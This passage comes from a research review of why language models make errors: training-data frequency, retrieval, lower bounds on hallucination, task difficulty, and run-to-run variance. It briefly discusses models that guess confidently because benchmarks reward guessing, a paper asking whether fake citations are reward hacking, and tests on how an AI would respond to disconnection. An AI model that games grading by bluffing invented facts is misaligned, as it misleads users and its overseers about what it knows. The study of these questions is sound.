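Retrieval means searching for relevant text and adding it to the question before the model answers. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, the effect of frequency reversed and models did best on rare facts, as people had. When an ordinary keyword search supplied three paragraphs instead, accuracy rose at every level of frequency, and most for rare facts. Accuracy still depended somewhat on frequency because the search was slightly less likely to find the answers to questions about rare facts.

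Mallen and colleagues found that retrieval can also make a model's answers worse. They compared the best GPT-3 model's answers to PopQA questions with and without one retrieved paragraph added to each question.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

The retrieved paragraph corrected 17% of the answers and turned 10% from right to wrong, a net gain of 7 percentage points. It contained the right answer in 88% of the cases it corrected, but in only 14% of those it made wrong. The harm was mainly on questions about popular subjects, which the model already knew about. The researchers therefore had the system search only if a subject's page views were below a threshold. Their best version answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 points better than any method that treated all questions alike.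 Page views predicted errors well enough for the system to decide, before the model answered, which questions needed a search.

### A lower bound on errors

These experiments do not establish how many errors are unavoidable. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a lower bound on errors about "arbitrary" facts, which nobody can infer from other facts, such as what a named person ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assumed an idealized setting in which the training text is free of errors, the world doesn't change, and no unseen claim is much more likely to be true than any other. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to questions and to answers of "I don't know".

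The bound depends on the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, which they call the singleton rate:

sr = (number of questions that the training data answer exactly once) / N,

where N is the number of training examples. The denominator counts statements, not distinct facts. Suppose the training text contains 100 million birthday statements. Of these, 20 million concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, and the other 80 million cover 2 million better-known people, 40 times each on average. The singleton rate is 20/100 = 20%, even though 20 of the 22 million people, or 91%, have their birthday mentioned only once.

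With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate then satisfies

error rate ≥ sr − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions. For birthdays it is 364, so 2/W is about 0.005. The next term allows for chance in which facts the training text happens to contain, and for N = 100 million it is about 0.015. The lower bound is therefore 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 18% minus δ. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate it would be less than 8%, so the rule of thumb that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% errors applies only to very large training sets.

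The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For the set of answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/W, it is the difference between their total frequency in the model's output and their total frequency in real text. Pretraining tends to keep this difference small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce the training penalty.

The bound also requires that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, and that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. In the example, about 20% of such questions concern people whose birthdays the training text never mentions, and a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The singletons are only used to estimate that share, so the model need not get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model exists whose error rate is barely above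 the singleton rate, and a model could achieve this by memorizing everything it has seen.

The theory therefore does not explain the gradient that Kandpal and colleagues measured. They discarded every question with no matching documents, so their data largely excludes the questions for which errors are unavoidable. BLOOM's many errors on facts with around 10 matching documents must have other causes, such as small adjustments and interference. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about invented references to academic papers. Most papers probably appear several times in the training text, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model's limited capacity may be one cause.

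The proof in Kalai and colleagues starts from a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is true or an error. Any language model can do this by accepting statements it gives a high enough probability. They show that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate on this task, apart from corrections like those above. Since nothing distinguishes a birthday the model has not seen from the other 364 dates, the model cannot tell the true date from the false ones, and it will also write false dates. The proof does not depend on a particular model design.

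In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in simulations. The rate of false statements started near zero and rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of a small corpus, halved that rate in some cases but made the model less well calibrated. This is consistent with the bound, which allows fewer errors when δ is larger.

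Kalai and colleagues argue that errors of factual recall are inevitable only in calibrated base models, not in all language models as others have claimed. A program that answered questions using only a database and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else, would never produce a made-up fact. Developers can also train a base model further to decline questions.

### Whether grading causes the guesses

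If post-training can teach a model to decline, something else must explain why confident errors persist. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to tests that reward guessing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers strictly as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with invented details.

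They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with 80% confidence in its answer then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point if it answers and 0 if it declines, so it should decline. They want this rule in the main benchmarks, because a few specialized tests for invented facts would not change developers' incentives while the best-known leaderboards still reward guesses.

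*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a language model does not choose whether to answer, since its design forces it to produce a next token. This objection is weak because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more likely after some questions than others. A better objection would be that the model has no usable signal of which questions it can't answer correctly, in which case new grading rules would make it decline the wrong ones.

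*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes but do not separate them empirically. It proposes comparing questions about obscure works that exist with questions that have no answer. The model's ability is about equally low in both cases, but an honest answer looks different. Without such a test, the grading argument explains why a model might guess when it lacks a fact, but not how many errors better grading would remove. Training-data frequency matters either way because it affects which facts the model lacks.

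### Rare facts in newer models

Researchers can repeat the original measurements on models whose training text is public. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability that OLMo, one such model, recalled it correctly. This shows a strong association between frequency and recall in a model that had been trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens at that point, but the figure is not comparable to the 0.4 for GPT-3, which relates page views to whether individual answers were right. Researchers can also pick out names that occur exactly once in the training text, as *LUMOS* (2026) does for OLMo 2, but this requires access to that text.

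The most informative results for stronger models are in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which separates facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested, but failed to recall 26–34% when they answered directly and 11–12% when they reasoned first. Reasoning thus removed more than half of the failures without giving the models any new information. Perhaps writing down related facts helps a model recall the missing one.

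Failures to recall varied with popularity and with the direction of the question. A model may be able to name a book's author but not name the book when given the author. Rarity therefore still predicts errors in these models, but in this test the reason is now usually that the model can't recall from the question something it has learned. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports something similar from the models' probabilities. In 16–47% of the false answers from models trained to follow instructions, the model had given substantial probability to the correct answer, as in the invented example of Lucca. This share of errors rose with model size, which doesn't mean that larger models made more errors overall.

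These results also limit what the theory of unseen facts can explain. If a model has stored at least 95% of the facts in a test, facts missing from the training text can account for at most a few percent of its answers. This figure depends on which facts the test covers, and would be very different for a test about what private individuals ate for lunch.

The drop in accuracy from common to rare facts seems to have shifted towards rarer facts rather than become less steep. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that the leading models increasingly give the same standard answers to common factual questions, so it tests them on facts from text that developers usually filter out of training data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that models have improved mostly on frequent facts and that their performance still falls as facts become rarer, though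 not in a straight line.

On an old benchmark, such a shift can look like a flattening of the curve. Most TriviaQA questions concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 matching documents in the training text that Kandpal and colleagues examined. If a newer model reliably recalls anything that appears in at least 100 documents, its accuracy on TriviaQA will be about the same at every frequency, even though it may still fail on most facts that appear in only 5. The evidence for a shift is indirect because it comes from different tests on different models, and none of these studies tracks how the curve changed between the models of 2022 and those of 2026.

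A model with a search tool needs only one good document that the tool can find, whereas a model that answers from memory needs many documents during training. Search can therefore find a fact that appears in a single indexed obituary, but a fact about someone with a famous namesake may still be hard to find. The retrieval figures above come from models of 2022 or earlier that received whatever paragraph the search returned. A newer model that can reject a bad result and search again may lose fewer correct answers. But Kalai and colleagues note that a search sometimes fails to produce a confident answer, and that right-or-wrong grading then still rewards guessing.

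## Frequency effects when difficulty is held equal

An obscure poet's birthplace is no harder to state than Dante's, so if a model knows only Dante's, the natural explanation is that Dante's appears more often in the training data. Most tasks don't allow such a clean comparison. Long words tend to be rarer than short ones, and fewer people write about advanced mathematics than about arithmetic, so a model that fails on rare items may be failing because they are hard. Similarly, if a model edits documents better in one profession than in another, it may have seen more of that profession's documents in training, or those documents may be easier to edit.

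### How difficulty can look like frequency

Suppose a model fails on 5% of easy items and 35% of hard ones, however often their content appeared in the training data. If 80% of common items are easy but only 20% of rare items are, the error rates over items are

common items: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 35% = 11%

rare items: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 35% = 29%.

Frequency has no effect here, but a researcher who compared only these two figures would conclude that rarity more than doubles the error rate. If rarity caused the errors instead, and most easy items were common, comparing error rates by difficulty alone would likewise make difficulty look like the cause.

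Comparing common and rare items of equal difficulty would separate the two effects, but only if difficulty is measured accurately. Suppose that one difficulty label in ten is wrong. Among the items labelled "easy", 31% of the rare ones are then really hard, compared with 3% of the common ones, so the model fails on about 14% of the rare items and 6% of the common ones. This gap is smaller than before, but the researcher would still wrongly attribute it to frequency. Real measures of difficulty, such as three people's attempts at a word puzzle, can easily be this noisy. It is safer to build pairs of items that need the same procedure, or to control the training data directly.

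### Tasks with the same procedure

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, built such pairs to test a prediction about how pretraining shapes models. Because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, they expected models to do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks with only one right answer. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe the reasoning as a Bayesian analysis. In its simplest form, Bayes' rule gives

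P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the input. P(answer) is the answer's output probability, which is how likely that text is without considering the question. If a model could tell with certainty which answer fits, output probability would make no difference. But suppose the model is decoding a message and its reading of the letters favours the right answer over a wrong one by 100 to 1, while the wrong answer is 1,000 times as probable as text. The odds are then 10 to 1 for the wrong answer. If the model read the letters more reliably, and so favoured the right answer by 100,000 to 1, the odds would be 100 to 1 for the right answer. Output probability should therefore matter most on tasks that a model can only partly do.

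One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The steps are the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an unlikely string of words. The table gives the accuracy of the 2023 version of GPT-4 on this and similar comparisons. The letter-counting figures are from Ku and colleagues.

| Task | What varies | More probable or common | Less probable or rare |
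|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Counting the letters in a list | Answer is 30 or 29 | 97% | 17% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Frequency of the Pig Latin variant | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

Ordinary difficulty cannot explain the counting result, because a list of 30 letters takes slightly more work to count than a list of 29. The 97% accuracy also does not show that GPT-4 counted well, since a model that answered "30" for any list of about that length would get every 30-letter list right and every 29-letter list wrong. The high probability of a common answer can therefore raise accuracy without any improvement in the underlying skill.

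The frequency of the task also affects accuracy. Ciphers that shift letters by 13 are over 100 times more common in internet text than ciphers that shift them by 12, though both take the same work to decode. In one example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence correctly from a shift of 13 but not from a shift of 12. The original sentence was about something not being exactly planned from the beginning, but GPT-4's answer was about not being prepared for the apocalypse. The answer was fluent English, so a reader without the original would have had no reason to doubt it. GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31, which have no special use.

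McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which they expected models to fail, so the size of the effects in these comparisons does not carry over to everyday use. Tasks that follow the same procedure can also differ in difficulty for people. A sentence is easier to keep in mind than a string of unrelated words, so people, like models, might make more mistakes when reversing the unrelated words. This objection does not apply to the comparisons between 29 and 30 or between the two conversion formulas.

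Razeghi and colleagues (2022) found that models did better on arithmetic problems whose numbers occurred more often in the training text. However, common numbers are often small or round, which also makes them easier to calculate with, so this result supports the frequency explanation less directly than a matched pair does.

### A model trained to reason

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study with a September 2024 preview of OpenAI's o1, a model trained in reasoning. Output probability still had a large effect. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Training in reasoning should shrink this effect if output probability matters less when a model can do the task reliably.

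At first, task frequency made little difference to o1's accuracy. The model did about equally well on the common and rare tasks in each of five pairs, such as sorting words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. But its accuracy was so high that a real difference might not have shown. For example, if a model's ability is five units above an item's difficulty on an item response curve with a slope of 1, making the item one unit harder lowers the model's success rate only from 99.3% to 98.2%.

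The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in the list began with the letter i, so that o1 had to compare later letters, it was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. In the cipher task, o1 did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the answer was highly probable. When the answer was less probable, it did better with 13, the more common shift, so a rare task hurt performance more when the answer was also improbable.

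Frequency also affected how much o1 wrote before it answered. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. Extra reasoning can apparently make up for unfamiliarity. Accuracy scores don't reflect the extra tokens, but users who pay by the token would pay more. On three of the five pairs, however, token use was almost the same for the common and the rare task.

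McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could still affect a reasoning model in two ways. The model may drift towards probable text as it writes each step, or it may favour a line of reasoning because its conclusion sounds plausible. They propose adding components that make no probability judgments, such as a module that runs Python code. A correct decoding program works equally well on probable and improbable messages, so o1's figures should not be taken as estimates for newer assistants that can write and run one.

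### Errors unrelated to word frequency

The cipher results do not mean that rare content always causes errors. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words, randomly sampled from a public list of about 333,000. GPT-4o, the best of the eight, made at least one mistake in 17% of words, and most of the others failed on more than half.

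Errors were practically unrelated to a word's frequency, with a rank correlation between −0.05 and 0.02 for every model. The average frequency of a word's tokens correlated only slightly more strongly with errors, at −0.08 to −0.15. The best predictor was a measure of repetition, the number of letters minus the number of different letters, which correlated with errors at 0.45 to 0.72. The number of tokens in the word was a much weaker predictor, at 0.14 to 0.30, though splitting words into tokens may still contribute to the errors.

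In the same data, letter frequency is confounded with repetition within a word. Models made more counting errors on common letters such as "e" than on rare ones. Fu and colleagues explain that common letters are more likely to appear several times in a word, and that models miscount repeated letters.

Fu and colleagues measured how common the word in a letter-counting question was, while McCoy and colleagues also varied how probable the answer was in the cipher task. The probability of the answer could still affect letter counting. Most letters in a word occur only once, so "1" is the most common count, and a model that favours common answers would miscount the repeated letters. The correlations can't separate this effect from the extra work of finding and adding up the repetitions.

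In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (2020), Yu, Sie and colleagues found an equally clear null result for grammar. They gave three early models, including GPT-2, pairs of sentences such as "The cat walks" and "The cat walk" and measured how strongly each model favoured the grammatical one. They tested each model on at least 700 nouns across ten grammatical tasks, with 500 sets of sentences per noun in each task. Noun frequency explained no more than 0.1% of the variation in performance. The models did no worse on nouns that occurred around 100 times in a corpus than on nouns that occurred a million times.

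Nouns that models handled well on one task tended to be ones they handled well on others, and 24 of the 30 comparisons between models showed significant positive correlations. Yu and colleagues infer that something in the training text other than frequency makes some nouns easier for models, but they do not identify it.

A likely reason for the null result is that agreement only requires the model to know whether a noun is singular or plural. Yu and colleagues found that models could learn the grammar of an invented noun such as "wug" from a few example sentences. More exposure adds little after 100 mentions, but frequency may still matter below that level. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues tested how well models trained on small amounts of text handled words they had rarely seen, and performance fell sharply for the rarest.

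### Two forms of one verb

The results for verbs are more mixed. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in a missing word instead of continuing a text. They trained their own copies on English Wikipedia so they could count how often each verb form occurred in the training text. They hid the verb in a sentence and checked whether BERT gave a higher score to the form that agreed with the subject.

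Some of the test sentences were grammatical but meaningless, so the subject was the only clue to the correct verb form. BERT's error rate on these was 15.6% if the subject and verb had appeared together in a training sentence and 17.6% if they never had. BERT had therefore learned something close to a general rule, since a system that had only memorized pairs would have been wrong half the time on pairs it had never seen.

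The model often broke the rule when the wrong verb form was much more common. In the nonsense sentences, the error rate was 2.2% when the right form was at least 16 times as frequent as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as frequent as the right one. For example, "combat", which is also a noun, appeared 102 times as often as "combats".

A verb form that is rare compared with its alternative is usually rare in absolute terms too. To separate the two effects, Wei and colleagues changed the frequencies in the training text and retrained BERT. They confirmed that both absolute and relative frequency caused errors, apparently in different ways. When a verb form was rare in absolute terms, BERT often had not learned whether it was singular or plural. That did not explain the effect of relative frequency, where BERT tended to choose the more common form even when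 that form violated subject-verb agreement.

Scoring may partly explain the difference from Yu and colleagues' result. Their score for a noun averages the model's preference for "The cat walks" over "The cat walk" and its preference for "The cats walk" over "The cats walks". A general bias towards "walk" lowers the first preference and raises the second by the same amount, so it cancels out in the average. Their null result therefore applies to noun frequency and does not rule out competition between verb forms.

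Frequency can also describe how common a whole language is in training text. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* tested six models on inflecting made-up words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The size of the language community, which affects how much training text exists, predicted accuracy better than the complexity of the grammar. But a comparison of only four languages cannot rule out other differences between them as the explanation.

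### Tracing answers to the training text

These studies each cover one narrow skill. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, used one counting method on four kinds of task. They studied the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and whose training text, a collection called the Pile, is public. For each test they looked for phrases in the questions that were close in meaning to phrases in the answers. They then counted how many documents in the Pile contained both phrases and computed

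P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents with both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase.

If a question phrase occurs 4,000 times and 1,000 documents contain both phrases, the estimate is 0.25. Wang and colleagues compared these estimates with the probabilities the models gave to the answer phrases. A high rank correlation means that the models' probabilities followed the proportions in the training text. The researchers call this distributional memorization.

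The correlation was highest on trivia questions, at over 0.35 with three-word phrases, and it rose with the size of the model. On questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, it was over 0.25 for subjects that depend mainly on knowledge and generally weaker for those that depend on reasoning. Translation and school mathematics problems showed no significant correlation. Even the trivia correlation is modest, at about 12% of shared variation in ranks.

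In the larger models, performance still rose with the number of matching phrases on all four kinds of task, including translation and mathematics. Relevant text can help a model learn a skill without making it reproduce the proportions in that text. For example, a model that has read more French may translate French better and still use combinations of phrases that never occurred in training, as the larger Pythia models increasingly did. But the mathematics result is weak because the models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, so Wang and colleagues had to compare the wording of the models' solutions with the correct ones instead of counting right answers.

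In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions for two of the tests in two versions, one closer to the training text and one further from it. On trivia, the familiar wording gave better results for all five models, for example 28.7% against 23.2% for the largest Pythia model. On mathematics, the unfamiliar wording was better for every model, but by at most 1.6 percentage points. Since each test used only one instruction of each type, some other difference in wording could be responsible.

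In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2026) study the words that test items share with the training text. They separate formal knowledge, such as grammar, from functional knowledge, which a model needs to use language for a purpose. Overlap with the training text mostly helped on functional tasks. When the researchers replaced words in the items without changing the meaning, performance fell, though less on formal tasks. This is better evidence than a simple correlation with overlap because the content of each question stayed the same. However, a less common word can still make a question harder to read, for people as well as models.

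Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, controlled the data themselves. They trained models from scratch on different text collections and measured how closely each collection's word frequencies matched those of a test:

cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) log P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of word w in the test and P(w) is its share in the training text. If a test consists of two equally common words that each make up one in 1,000 words of the training text, the value is about 10 bits. If they make up only one in 4,000, it is about 12 bits. Lower values mean a closer match.

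Models of 3.36 billion parameters were more accurate on all eight tests shown when trained on the collection with the closer match. The collections also differ in quality and subject matter, so the researchers then selected documents from within one collection. They trained every model on 70 billion tokens, but for each successive model they kept a smaller share of the documents, choosing those that best matched seven target tests. Average accuracy on the seven tests rose each time the share shrank, while accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend.

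The experiment shows that changing the training text can change error rates even when the amount of training is the same. It does not show that word frequency alone is responsible, because a filter that favours documents containing words from a science test will also select more documents about science. The result is about average scores and does not predict which test questions a model will miss.

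### Setting the frequencies in training

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating frequency. It tested models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but the training text mentions France about three times as often. Choosing the country with more mentions is often a good guess, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more (the logarithms of area and number of mentions have a correlation of 0.62).

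The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text plus example comparisons. At many points during training, they tested whether the model's choice was best predicted by how often it had seen each country so far, which country the question named first, or the countries' true sizes. They asked every question with the countries in both orders, so that a preference for a position in the sentence would not look like a preference for a country.

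Early in training, the models tended to choose the country they had seen more often. Later they tended to choose by position, and then they learned to give the right answer. They reached this last stage only if example comparisons made up at least 0.1% of the training text. With 1%, they went directly from choosing by frequency to answering correctly.

The researchers then changed the text to mention all countries about equally often. The early preference for familiar countries became much weaker, and the models learned the task sooner. This is direct evidence that uneven frequencies cause the shortcut. Even late in training on ordinary text, the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more familiar country. The same phases appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters trained on natural text, although some tasks and model sizes skipped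 a phase.

Adding training data does not always remove an error. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, a controlled 2026 study of grammar, added training examples of the constructions on which small models usually do badly. The models improved substantially on most of them, so a lack of exposure had been a large part of the problem. But they stayed below chance on one construction, meaning that they still preferred the wrong form. That construction involves words such as "herself", which must match "sister" rather than the nearer noun "boys" in "The sister of the boys hurt herself".

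*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) examines errors in an artificial game where every frequency is known. The preprint uses small recurrent networks, an older design than current language models use. In each round, the network sees four numbers placed in five slots. The total in the first slot determines whether the board is low, neutral or high. The network has to predict the next board's category. The most recent board that was not neutral determines the probability of each category.

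On average the predictions were almost perfect, but on some specially constructed sequences the network misplaced about 25% of the probability. It also misclassified some boards, mostly those whose total was close to a cutoff between categories. In the basic design, all boards within each of the three categories are equally likely to appear in training, so the rarity of individual boards cannot explain why errors were concentrated near the cutoffs. However, boards near a cutoff make up only 2.5% of low boards, so the network may still have been trained on too few of them.

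The input format also affected the number of errors. The networks misread between 0 and 2 boards when Tsiokos supplied the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, but between 10 and 317 when he supplied the same totals as numbers on a scale. The frequencies and correct answers were the same in both versions, so neither predictor accounts for the difference.

### What a frequency count can miss

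Outside such experiments, a frequency count is an estimate, and different methods count different things. Developers do not publish the training text for most commercial models, so Fu and colleagues used word frequencies from a public collection of a trillion words. This is reasonable for ordinary English words, whose frequency ranking probably differs little between large collections, but riskier for material that a developer may have bought, written specially or filtered out.

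Even with the full text, a program that searches for exact words will miss paraphrases. A search for "Dante" and "Florence" misses a document that uses "the Florentine poet" instead. Chan and colleagues reduced the problem by combining the different names of each country. Wang and colleagues used similarity in meaning to choose their phrase pairs, but they still counted exact phrases in the training text. Tasks are even harder to count because people can ask for a list in reverse alphabetical order in many ways, and a document may contain such a list without naming the task.

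Exact phrases in the training text can still account for many of a model's next-word predictions. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites work by Nguyen in which rules based on short word sequences from that text reproduced a model's top prediction 68–79% of the time. However, Nguyen searched for the best rule for each prediction, so the result does not show that the right rule could have been chosen beforehand.

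Counts of the pretraining text leave out the tasks a model trains on during reinforcement learning. A model can therefore have trained heavily on a kind of task that is rare on the internet. This may be one reason why o1 did so well on rare versions of common tasks, but OpenAI has not published enough about its training to check. Frequency in the pretraining text probably predicts errors less well on tasks that developers can score automatically than on obscure facts, which few training problems would cover.

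### Where each predictor works better

Frequency predicts errors better than difficulty does when the model has to recall the answer and the question contains no helpful clue. When the model can work out the answer, difficulty is the better predictor, as long as it is measured by what is hard for models. For letter counting, the number of repeated letters is such a measure, but human ratings would not be. For multi-step mathematics, the direct evidence against frequency as a predictor comes from models that could hardly solve the problems, so it only weakly supports claims about current models.

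Output probability matters even in tasks with a fixed procedure, especially when a more common answer closely resembles the right one. A user who needs a list reversed or a cipher decoded should be most careful with results that read too smoothly. The same reasoning suggests checking work outside these tests wherever it departs from a familiar version, such as a contract with one nonstandard clause or a formula that uses 31 where the textbook has 32, because a model is most likely to substitute the familiar version there. Neither a difficulty score for the whole task nor a count of how often its subject appears in the training text would identify these places.

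## Errors that change from run to run

A question's difficulty and the frequency of its content in the training text are the same in every run, so they can't explain why a model gets the question right in one run and wrong in the next. They may still help predict which questions this happens to. The variation comes from how software picks each token, differences in the servers' arithmetic, and changes in the wording of the request.

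### Where the variation comes from

The software that runs a language model picks each next token, usually at random in line with the model's probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the choice is:

chance of picking a token ∝ p^(1/T),

where p is the model's probability for that token. At T = 1 the software follows the model's probabilities exactly, and as T approaches 0 it always picks the most probable token. Take the invented poet Dante Alberti, for whose birthplace the model gave Florence 40% and the correct Lucca 15%. At T = 1 the model answers "Lucca" in 15% of runs, and at T = 0 it answers "Florence" every time. A temperature of zero removes the variation in this case, but the model is then always wrong.

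Outputs can still differ at temperature zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives the example that (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Willison (2025) quotes research by the company Thinking Machines that found the main cause to be changes in batch size. Servers process requests from many users in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and a different batch size can change the order of the arithmetic. A common explanation had been that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

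The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But once the software picks a different token, everything the model writes afterwards can change. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a vendor's account of the same research, 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. Making the arithmetic independent of batch size made all the outputs match, but required about 34% more computation. Many of the 80 outputs may have given the same answer in different words.

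Users add variation too, because two people with the same request rarely word it the same way. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which changes in format alone moved a model's accuracy on one task by up to 76 percentage points. Agents also deal with websites and customers that respond differently each time, so a small difference early in a task can grow.

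### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into bias, the same mistake in every run, and variance, the spread of outcomes between runs. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question ten times, and the question has four options, of which A is correct.

| Answers in ten runs | Error rate over runs | Squared bias | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
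| B ten times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 60% |

These values come from writing each answer as a list, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and averaging the lists over the ten runs. In the bottom row, the average is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and the correct list is (1, 0, 0, 0). Squared bias is half the sum of the squared differences between them, or ½ × (0.36 + 3 × 0.04) = 0.24. Variance is half the average squared distance between each run's list and the average list, which here is 0.36. Squared bias and variance add up to the error rate, which is 0.6 in this row.

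The lower two rows have the same error rate, but the model that keeps returning to B has more bias. Recording only whether each run succeeded would not distinguish them, and it would also hide the variation in a model that is nearly always wrong but gives different wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. A model that picked a date at random each time would fail in 364 runs out of 365, and by this calculation exactly half of that model's error would be variance.

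### Longer reasoning and larger models

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to study how models fail as tasks require more reasoning. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about an AI system's own goals and conduct, such as how it would respond to being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 samples per question, each with a new random seed. On the science and general knowledge questions they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variation in those results reflects both random sampling and changes to the input.

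Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of all error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = sum of variance over questions / sum of error over questions.

For multiple-choice questions, they mostly used a logarithmic version of the split, which uses the probabilities of all the options instead of a single choice. Two other versions, including one based on squared differences, gave similar results. For software repairs, they compared which automatic tests each attempt passed.

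The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. For every model and task, the share of variance was higher for questions with longer reasoning. For the Qwen3 models, the relationship was nearly identical at all sizes, even though the larger models were more accurate.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues divided the samples for each question at the median reasoning length or, for software repairs, at the median number of actions. Accuracy was about the same in the two halves, but variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer half. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the variation. A model might reason longer in a particular run because it has already made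 a mistake.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced the share of variance for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So although an unusually long run is a warning sign, it is not a reason to limit how long a model can reason.

The effect of model size depended on difficulty. Hägele and colleagues grouped the general knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared models with up to 32 billion parameters. On easy questions, the share of error due to variance fell as models grew. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every difficulty, but on the hardest questions their bias fell faster than their variance, so inconsistency made up the larger part of the remaining error. The researchers also trained small models to imitate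 a step-by-step mathematical optimizer, and bias again fell faster than variance as these models grew.

Averaging several runs reduces variance without changing bias. In an experiment with 320 samples per science question from o4-mini, averaging E runs divided the variance by E, as theory predicts. In the bottom row of the table, averaging four runs would cut the variance from 0.36 to 0.09 and leave the squared bias at 0.24, so variance's share of the error would drop from 60% to 27%. Averaging is rarely practical for actions such as issuing refunds.

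### Criticism of the measure

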